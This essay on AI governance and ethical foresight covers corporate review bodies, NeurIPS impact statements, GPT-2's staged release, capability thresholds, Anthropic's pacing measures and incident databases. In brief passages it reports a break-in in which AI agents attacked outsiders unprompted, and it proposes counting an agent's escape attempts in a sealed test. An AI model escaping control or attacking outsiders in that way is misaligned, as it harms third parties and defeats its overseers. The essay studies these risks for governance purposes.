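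Google has since divided this work among several bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) described an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which works with an AGI Safety Council led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. In a later post, Google DeepMind (2025) said the Responsibility and Safety Council is responsible for monitoring emerging risks, reviewing ethics and safety assessments, and putting safeguards in place.

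Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds two more. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members from Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about long-term opportunities and risks. The council looks furthest ahead but can only advise, while the forum, which has the clearest power to block a release, considers models that are ready for release. This division is awkward for ethical foresight because a company needs to act early on distant effects. However, the council includes people who could redirect the whole company.

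Keeping reviewers independent is also difficult. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google decided to transfer an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its public policy and lobbying organisation. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The move might give the team more influence over policy, but it puts reviewers further from the researchers and closer to people whose job is to defend the company.

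None of these accounts describes a research project before and after review. Reviewers may well have changed many projects in private, and a company has good reasons to keep an abandoned idea secret. It could still publish how many projects its reviewers approved, altered, delayed and stopped each year, with a few examples old enough to be safe to disclose.

### Stanford's condition on grant money

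In 2020, Stanford University tried giving reviewers control over funding through its new Ethics and Society Review. The review covers risks to society, whereas an ordinary university ethics board protects the people who take part in a study. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021).

Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme submit a short statement with their proposal. In it they name the risks their work might pose to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. The programme first judges the proposals on scientific merit. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then reads the statements for the proposals the programme wants to fund. The panel may accept a statement, or send comments and discuss them with the researchers until it is satisfied, and the programme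 releases the money only after the panel has approved the statement.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals for a large AI grant programme. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, all 26 researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 15 of them (58 per cent) said it had influenced the design of their project.

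This is better evidence than any of the AI companies' review bodies has published, because it concerns the design of research that hadn't yet begun. It is still fairly weak, because with so few answers the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers were also judging their own projects, in a survey run by the people who had designed the review, and nobody compared the final designs with those of similar unreviewed projects. Even so, a sceptic would have to explain why 15 people reported an influence when they could just as easily have said they had already thought of everything.

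Stanford later extended the review to grant programmes outside AI. The method would be harder to use in a frontier laboratory. A Stanford researcher needs the grant and can't get it without going through the panel, whose members don't profit from the project. In a company, the person who controls the budget usually wants the project to succeed. A company could do something similar by holding back part of a project's computing power until a panel from outside the project accepts the team's statement. The panel would also have to review the project again at later stages, since an early proposal reveals so little.

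### The NeurIPS impact statement

NeurIPS controls publication, which researchers want almost as much as money. In 2020 it required broader impact statements covering the ethical aspects of the work and its possible effects on society, good and bad.

Two later studies examined many more statements than the 35 that Boyarskaya and her colleagues read. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 300 in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The researchers who wrote the statements differed widely in how specific and certain they were, and in whom they expected to prevent the harm. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They concluded that a conference needs to give authors better incentives, clearer guidance, and more chance to discuss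 the statements openly.

The timing was probably a bigger problem than the wording. Authors wrote their statements when they submitted the paper, after they had chosen the question, built the system and run the experiments. By then they could add a warning, withhold code or choose a different next project, but they could hardly change this one. The studies analysed the statements and didn't follow authors' later work, so they can't show whether anyone chose a different project as a result.

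Ethical review at NeurIPS affected publication in a few cases. In 2020, the conference rejected four papers after ethics reviewers examined them and accepted seven on condition that the authors make changes. These were a tiny share of the more than 9,000 submissions, though the possibility of rejection may have influenced other submissions.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors indicate whether their paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, answering yes, no or not applicable with a brief justification. Another question covers safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is not by itself grounds for rejection. The checklist is easier to complete and check than the statement was, but authors still fill it in at the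 end of the research, which was also a weakness of the statement.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

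OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the model released in May, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. Doubling the model's size in the last step therefore made its text only slightly more convincing. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

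Many researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and that withholding GPT-2 kept academics from studying it. Withholding it also worked only briefly. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could reproduce it for $672.

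The fear that GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing lies now looks mistaken, though it looks roughly right about the model's successors. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its much better models, though none had gained much of an audience. An early warning about the wrong model can still be useful, and this one did little harm, since most users only had to wait a few months for a tool of limited use. But because the delay was such a small sacrifice, it is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a model worth billions.

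Staging clearly changed how OpenAI released GPT-2. It also set a pattern, since OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through its own service in 2020 and didn't publish the weights. There is no sign that staging slowed the research. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, within about a year.

### Capability thresholds

Staged release leaves a company to decide at each step what the evidence means. A capability threshold is an attempt to make that decision before anyone has a finished product to defend. It begins with a conditional forecast, such as "if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and anyone can use it without restrictions, the risk of an epidemic becomes unacceptable". The company then chooses a test for the capability, states which safeguards a model that passes would need, and commits not to release such a model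 until those safeguards work.

Google defines its Critical Capability Levels as thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks if nobody took precautions. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and systematic manipulation of users. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended the company's safety reviews to some large internal deployments, which would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The latest version of the framework, from April 2026, also requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, welcomes the tighter security but calls the section on governance thin, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

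There is good evidence that thresholds have affected releases. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model had, including filters against questions about biological weapons and tighter protection of the weights. The company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It might have taken the same precautions without a written policy, but it had planned them for this situation and put them in place before it was sure they were necessary.

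Evidence that thresholds restrain the research itself is harder to find. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It also promised to define each new level before training models that reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude Opus 4.

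In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version 3.0. According to GovAI, its main justification was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. A company has the strongest reason to rewrite a commitment to stop when stopping is expensive, which is also when the commitment matters most.

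Thresholds have a second weakness, which would remain even if every company kept its commitments. They depend on a forecast that a given capability leads to a given harm, and almost nobody checks that forecast. For example, a threshold based on the virology test that o3 passed would have triggered safeguards before such models measurably helped beginners in the laboratory. Most people would accept safeguards that come too early, but a badly chosen test could also miss a danger.

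California's SB 53 makes these documents compulsory but doesn't dictate their content. Developers of frontier models must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. The state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its framework, but the developer may revise the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic makes its more ambitious promises in a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, so it can withdraw them more easily than the commitments in its framework.

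### The EU code and models that do not exist yet

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more planning for future models than most company frameworks do. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For each tier, signatories describe the safeguards they would need once a model reached it. They must also justify their estimates of when they will reach a higher tier, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

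This comes close to making ethical foresight a formal duty. A company that expects to reach the next tier in eight months but needs a year to build the safeguards will have a written record that they won't be ready in time. Signatories also agree to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

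The code leaves it to companies to write the tiers, decide which risks are acceptable and make the forecasts. The EU's AI Office receives the documents and can question them, which is more outside scrutiny than a voluntary framework gets. But companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help reduce the risks, so the public can rarely learn whether an estimate delayed a training run. Companies may also be tempted to forecast late dates, since early ones create work. The AI Office could discourage this by comparing each company's past estimates with what happened.

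### Slowing the research in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies thought such policies were not enough. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole field.

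Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what groups of agents might do. He forecast that more capable agents, if they behaved as badly, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

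Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed legislation and announced measures Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for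 research on making later models more capable. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

This is the strongest case so far of foresight changing the research. Anthropic delayed training a model that didn't exist yet, and Amodei says no incident at the company prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

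All this evidence comes from the company, however. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could know that the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought that an employee would expose such a public deception. The evaluators inside the company could confirm whether the pause was real if they have seen a training schedule from before the decision and are allowed to say so. The figure of 18,000 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems were serious.

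Several forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model of rapid AI progress to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

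| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
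| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that the model underestimates the effect slightly, but even twice the estimated gain would be less than a week. A waiting period gains more because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock explain that this gain is still limited because researchers carry on with their previous best model, which is only a little worse. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the developer keeps to them throughout a period of very rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted its own as an experiment.

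These numbers are uncertain, and the two sets of estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same group's models. But they allow a rough comparison with Amodei's goal of gaining an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months after every new model. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days.

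In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values the practice a company gets in using this kind of brake. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which one company or country can't achieve alone.

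The value of a delay depends partly on how the time is used. If Anthropic improves its security enough to prevent thieves from stealing the next model, the delay helps even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Blanchette and Vaast argue in *Cyber attacks?* that companies should use the time for anticipatory thinking, so that they foresee unlikely but serious failures instead of only repairing each one after it happens. Anthropic has described security fixes and staff moves, which are useful but mostly address dangers it already knew about.

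### Competition and self-review

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages its rivals to race as well. He also suspects that some applicants praise the company's practices because they want the job. Anthropic's position could both spread good practices and encourage racing, but neither writer measures these effects.

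Amodei calls six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in a single day, but the rise gives no support to the idea that shares always fall when a company is cautious. It may also mean that investors expected the delay to do the company very little harm, which would agree with the estimate of two to three days.

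A law that applied to everyone would remove part of the pressure, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies would then no longer be the only judges of their own work. Lifland supports this power, but he expects the judgements to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. In the meantime, outside evaluators are a partial remedy. Their value depends on what they are allowed to publish, and limits on publication were a weakness of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

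### A commitment for the software agent

The team with the software agent can borrow from several of these arrangements. Its arithmetic favoured a staged release at the middle estimate of the risk, but it still has to decide what would start each stage and who could stop it. It might write the following before training resumes, with the numbers chosen for illustration:

> We will test the agent every two weeks on 50 flaws that took human specialists more than a week to find. If it finds 30, we will assume that it may soon match the specialists. From then on, nobody outside the project may use it, and we will store its weights under the company's strictest security. Maintainers of free software may have access once an outside team has tried for two weeks to get past the safeguards and failed. Other customers must wait at least another three months. The head of security and an independent chair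 receive every result the day we get it, and either of them can stop the next step. If the project leader objects, all three write down their reasons, and the step waits until the board's risk committee decides, which it must do within ten working days. We will publish the decision and any dissent within six months, without details that would help an attacker. If a rival releases a similar agent, we may bring the dates forward, but we may not drop a safeguard unless the independent chair agrees.

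The threshold of 30 is deliberately low because an agent can improve a lot between tests. The last clause covers a rival's release, when the team will most want to break its promise. Such a release can be a sound reason to hurry, since attackers may already have a similar tool and maintainers need one to keep up. But the project leader would benefit from hurrying in any case, so someone who wouldn't benefit makes the decision about safeguards.

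## Checking and revising the assessment as the research advances

The software team's commitment rests on estimates that will soon be out of date. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) similarly warned that their list of 21 risks, a snapshot compiled between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, would need updating. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", so anyone can check which of the anticipated ones have since occurred.

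### Dates, owners and signposts

Every entry in an assessment should include the date someone last checked it and the name of the person who will check it next. Naming a department isn't enough. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different people at OpenAI knew about different warning signs, and someone personally responsible for the risk of agents escaping might have connected them.

Each entry also needs a signpost, like those the team chose for its scenarios. A good signpost is much more likely in one future than in the others. "More news stories about AI and hacking" is a poor one because they would appear in almost any future. It also helps to set a date by which the event should have happened, since its absence is then evidence too. Some events are important enough to reopen an entry immediately. The team might record three of its entries like this:

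| Entry | Signpost | Owner and next check | Reopen at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at organisations with outdated software | By June, a published model matches the agent on a public test | Head of security, monthly | An outsider gets past the safeguards |
| A faulty repair spreads | Maintainers accept most repairs within minutes | The engineer who runs the service, weekly | The team has to withdraw a repair |
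| Fewer cancelled operations | Half of hospitals install repairs within 30 days | A hospital technician outside the company, every three months | A large manufacturer refuses to approve the repairs |

Organisations seldom keep such records current without pressure. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe the models they share on Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, down from 17 per cent two years earlier. About 85 per cent of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

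A legal duty to report regularly doesn't solve this. Companies that sell shares in the United States must file reports telling investors about risks that could matter to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 incidents in which the companies' AI systems had caused harm. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 5 per cent it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in about 1 per cent it revised its text to mention the incident.

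Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the kind of harm that occurred when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind that occurred when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Companies write these filings for investors and may have better private assessments. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide risks, though 42 per cent of incidents still had no matching disclosure when they used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones.

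### What one test result can change

The software team's middle estimate gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI agent would match the best human specialists within two years. Suppose the agent now finds 20 of the 50 hard flaws in the fortnightly test. That is short of the 30 at which the team promised to restrict access, but it is more than anyone expected. The team judges such a result to be three times as likely if the capability is on its way as it would be otherwise. It can then update its estimate using odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

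1. The old odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.
2. Multiplying by three gives new odds of 4.5.
3. The new probability is 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1), or about 82 per cent.
4. With the other two links in the chain unchanged, the chance of a major attack is 0.82 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 8.2 per cent, up from 6.

This crosses the 8 per cent cut-off, above which withholding the agent is better than a staged release. One test result has therefore narrowly reversed the decision. By the team's own values, a staged release is now worth about −2 units and withholding zero, on a scale where the full benefit is 100.

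The estimated chance of an attack would have stayed below the cut-off if the team had judged the early result to be 2.6 times as likely in projects that succeed as in those that fail, instead of three times. Few teams could defend such a precise figure. Suppose the team got its ratio of three from ten earlier projects, five of which reached their goal. Three of those five had an equally good early result, compared with one of the five that failed. If the early result of one of those three had been slightly worse, the ratio would be two, the chance of an attack would be 7.5 per cent, and the team would go ahead with the staged release.

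The other links may also change. If the capability arrives sooner, the team has less time to build safeguards. If this raises the chance of inadequate safeguards from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would be 9.8 per cent. If the team instead takes the result as a warning and strengthens the safeguards, so that this chance falls to 0.4, the risk would be 6.5 per cent.

A more serious gap is that the calculation raises the expected harm but not the expected benefit. A more capable agent would probably also find more of the flaws that endanger hospitals. If the whole benefit depends on matching the specialists, it should rise in the same proportion as the risk, from 80 units to about 109. A staged release would then be worth 27 units, up from 20, and the same test result would strengthen the case for it. The benefit probably rises by less than that, since even a mediocre agent can make simple repairs.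 The team has to work out which benefits depend on the new capability before it acts on the update.

When the estimate is this close to the cut-off, it makes sense to choose the option that is easier to reverse. The team could postpone the first stage until the next test, a delay of two weeks. It could also decide in advance to change its plan only if the estimate rises above 10 per cent or falls below 6 per cent, so that the plan doesn't change every fortnight. The team can take cheap precautions, such as better security for the weights, before the estimate crosses either threshold.

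The updates would be misleading if the team counted the same evidence twice or ignored disappointing results. If the agent does equally well on the same 50 flaws next time, multiplying the odds by three again would raise the capability estimate to 93 per cent, although the team has learned almost nothing new. A team that updates only on impressive results will become more certain whatever the agent can do, so it should also lower its estimate after a disappointing one. On the figures from the ten projects, a poor result is half as likely if the capability is coming as if it is not, which would reduce the estimate from 60 to 43 per cent.

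### Comparing the list with recorded harms

Test results help a team revise its estimates of capability, but the team also needs to check whether it listed the right harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Two researchers classified each incident by the harm, its victims and its causes.

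Malicious use was a cause in 198 of the incidents, far more than any other. Many involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) used for fraud, political falsehoods and sexual images of real people. Invented facts, the fault that developers test for most visibly, were a cause in 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found mostly accidental harm to the systems' own users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. If they are right, a list based on incidents with one generation of technology can be a poor guide to the next.

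Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with 967 risks that researchers had described in published frameworks and with 869 incidents, mostly from news reports.

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
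| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

They conclude that developers and researchers both gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which made up 15 per cent of the incidents. The gap is very clear for developers but less so for researchers, since 17 per cent for malicious use as a whole isn't far from 22. A list also doesn't have to match the proportions of the incidents. One precise entry on fraud by impersonation would be more useful than many vague ones. But developers often wrote vague entries, such as a warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which leaves the reader to guess who might misuse them and how.

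Criminals' motives are fairly stable, and impersonating someone to get money is a very old crime, so malicious use may be easier to anticipate than Rao and colleagues suggest. They attribute the difficulty to unpredictable human behaviour, but developers may simply see anticipating misuse as somebody else's job.

### Two earlier forecasts of harm

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 other experts, including Dario Amodei, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how people might use AI to attack others. It considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, and illustrated the dangers with short stories. That report and the 2021 list by Weidinger and colleagues are now old enough to check against what has happened since.

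| Harm | Anticipated by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing impersonation of real people, eventually by video | Brundage and colleagues | Occurred: fraudsters used deepfakes of executives to defraud companies |
| Help with writing malicious code | Weidinger and colleagues | Occurred: criminals used ChatGPT to create malware |
| False legal information | Weidinger and colleagues | Occurred, also in a new form: people presented AI's inventions in court |
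| Ransomware that uses AI-discovered flaws to infect hundreds of millions of devices | Brundage and colleagues | Not yet seen |
| A bomb hidden in a commercial cleaning robot kills a minister | Brundage and colleagues | Not yet seen |
| Sexual images of real people made without consent | Not among the 2018 scenarios | Occurred: dozens of recorded incidents |
| AI-written submissions overwhelm magazines | Neither | Occurred: several magazines closed their online submission portals |
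| Agents attack outsiders without anyone telling them to | Neither, because both excluded such cases | Occurred at Hugging Face |

Weidinger and colleagues predicted the kinds of harm well. They labelled all four malicious uses on their list as only anticipated, and at least two, fraud and help with cyberattacks, are now well documented. They judged the importance of harms less well. They mentioned students using AI to cheat in exams in only part of one sentence, and it became an everyday problem for teachers.

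The sexual images are the most instructive omission. AI image generators have existed since about 2017, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), so Brundage and colleagues didn't need to foresee a new capability to anticipate them. But they organised their scenarios around digital, physical and political security, and abuse of a classmate or former partner fits none of these well. They came close to predicting what happened to the magazines when they described attackers who would flood information channels with noise, but the flood came largely from people who seem to have wanted to be published.

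Other harms were missing because both reports had deliberately limited scopes. Brundage and colleagues excluded unintended harm. Weidinger and colleagues excluded models that combine text with images, and capabilities they thought were several years away. These exclusions were reasonable for a single report, but a team should keep its own exclusions on the list, each with an owner and a review date, so that someone notices if one becomes urgent.

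The scenarios that haven't happened are hard to grade. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they were not definitive forecasts, and the five years they covered ended in 2023. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, referred to the coming decade, which ends in 2028. The ransomware scenario is therefore overdue by the report's timeframe but could still happen within the announcement's.

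### What news reports leave out

These comparisons rely on databases that consist largely of news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters an incident must pass to get into one. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it and make it public, and the report then has to be picked up for the database and accepted as relevant. If one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, 59 per cent of cases will appear in the database. If another kind has a 50 per cent chance at each, only 3 per cent will. Two equally common harms could therefore differ about nineteenfold in the records.

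A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easily noticed because it is dramatic, new and in English. Discrimination by an algorithm may come to light only through a lawsuit. Harms that build up slowly may never be noticed, because they don't happen on a particular day. Hoffmann's examples are energy use, students who learn less because they rely on AI, and the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

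The choice of database also affects how many incidents a study counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of which come from a monitor run by the OECD. Li and colleagues left that monitor out of their study because it collects reports automatically and defines incidents more broadly. Excluding it from the study of children would have left 188 incidents.

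Trends in reported incidents are even less reliable than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that publicity about AI leads to more reports, while journalists may lose interest in failures that have become routine. Companies' own reports have a different problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic count harm they prevented, such as by banning accounts, together with harm that may have occurred. A team also needs to know how much people use a system, because if incidents double while use triples, there are fewer incidents per use.

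A recorded incident is good evidence that a harm can happen, so a team should add that harm to its list if it is missing. Finding no recorded incidents in a category is much weaker evidence that the harm is rare. The team would learn more about slow or hidden harms from school results, hospital records or repeated surveys than from the news.

### False alarm or successful warning

When a feared harm doesn't appear, the warning may have been wrong, people may have acted on it, or the harm may be late or unrecorded. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar credits early warnings with limiting the harm from discriminatory algorithms. Researchers had also proposed corrections and argued against using systems that nobody could correct.

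There is some evidence that the danger was real. Weidinger and colleagues recount how Amazon trained a program on its past hiring decisions to rank job applicants. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon corrected this, but the program still favoured men, and the company abandoned the project. The case shows that the feared mechanism operated and that people acted before it did more damage, though not that outside warnings prompted them to act.

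An audit of facial analysis software provides better evidence on that point. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of three companies' products, which were highest for women with darker skin. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products, all three companies had greatly reduced those errors. Products from two companies that the first audit had not named misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women. The companies may have differed in other ways, and an error in a test isn't yet harm to a person, but comparisons like this can distinguish a successful warning from a false alarm.

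Lazar also describes warnings that went too far. Shoshana Zuboff feared that technology companies would use personal data to control people like puppets. Studies have since found that advertising aimed at individuals has modest effects, if any. Companies did try it on a huge scale, so the feared control never came about because the mechanism was weaker than both critics and advertisers believed, not because anyone prevented it.

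A warning was probably justified if the harm returns when someone removes the protection, or if it is more common where nobody took precautions. It was probably a false alarm if people went ahead without precautions and little happened. The software team can test this safely by running the agent without its safeguards in a sealed environment and counting how often it tries to escape. It can also count the misuse its safeguards block and check how much harm followed when rivals released similar agents without them. The team should decide what would count as a false alarm before it sees the results, because the people who gave the warning will be inclined to credit it if little harm occurs.

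In Lazar's example, harm from discriminatory algorithms may be smaller than researchers feared, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure. Discrimination and toxic content made up 27 per cent of the incidents that Rao and colleagues examined, more than any other category, despite years of warnings. People whom a biased program rejects for a job may never find out why, so many cases are probably missing from the databases.

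### Auditing the benefits

Promised benefits rarely get even this much scrutiny. Several public databases record AI incidents, but no comparable record exists of benefits that failed to arrive. Weidinger and colleagues left benefits out of their study and said that these would need a separate analysis. A developer that predicted fewer cancelled operations can easily move on to another promise without anyone checking whether cancellations fell.

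Benefits raise much the same questions as harms. If the benefit doesn't appear, the promise may have been wrong, or something may have blocked it, such as hospitals having no time to install the repairs. The team can check whether hospitals that did have time gained anything. If the benefit does appear, it might have come about even without the agent.

A staged release makes checking easier because the customers still waiting can serve as a comparison. Suppose 40 hospitals want the agent and the team chooses by lot which 20 get it first. After six months, software failures and attacks cause an average of seven cancelled operations a month in those hospitals, down from ten before. In the waiting hospitals the average has also fallen, from ten to eight, perhaps because manufacturers have improved their own checks. The agent therefore probably accounts for only one of the three fewer cancellations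 a month. Someone who doesn't profit from the agent should count the cancellations.

This could affect the release decision more than the early test did. If a staged release brings 40 units of benefit instead of the 80 the team expected, the cut-off for withholding falls from 8 per cent to 4. The original risk estimate of 6 per cent would then have been too high for any release, even without new evidence about the danger.
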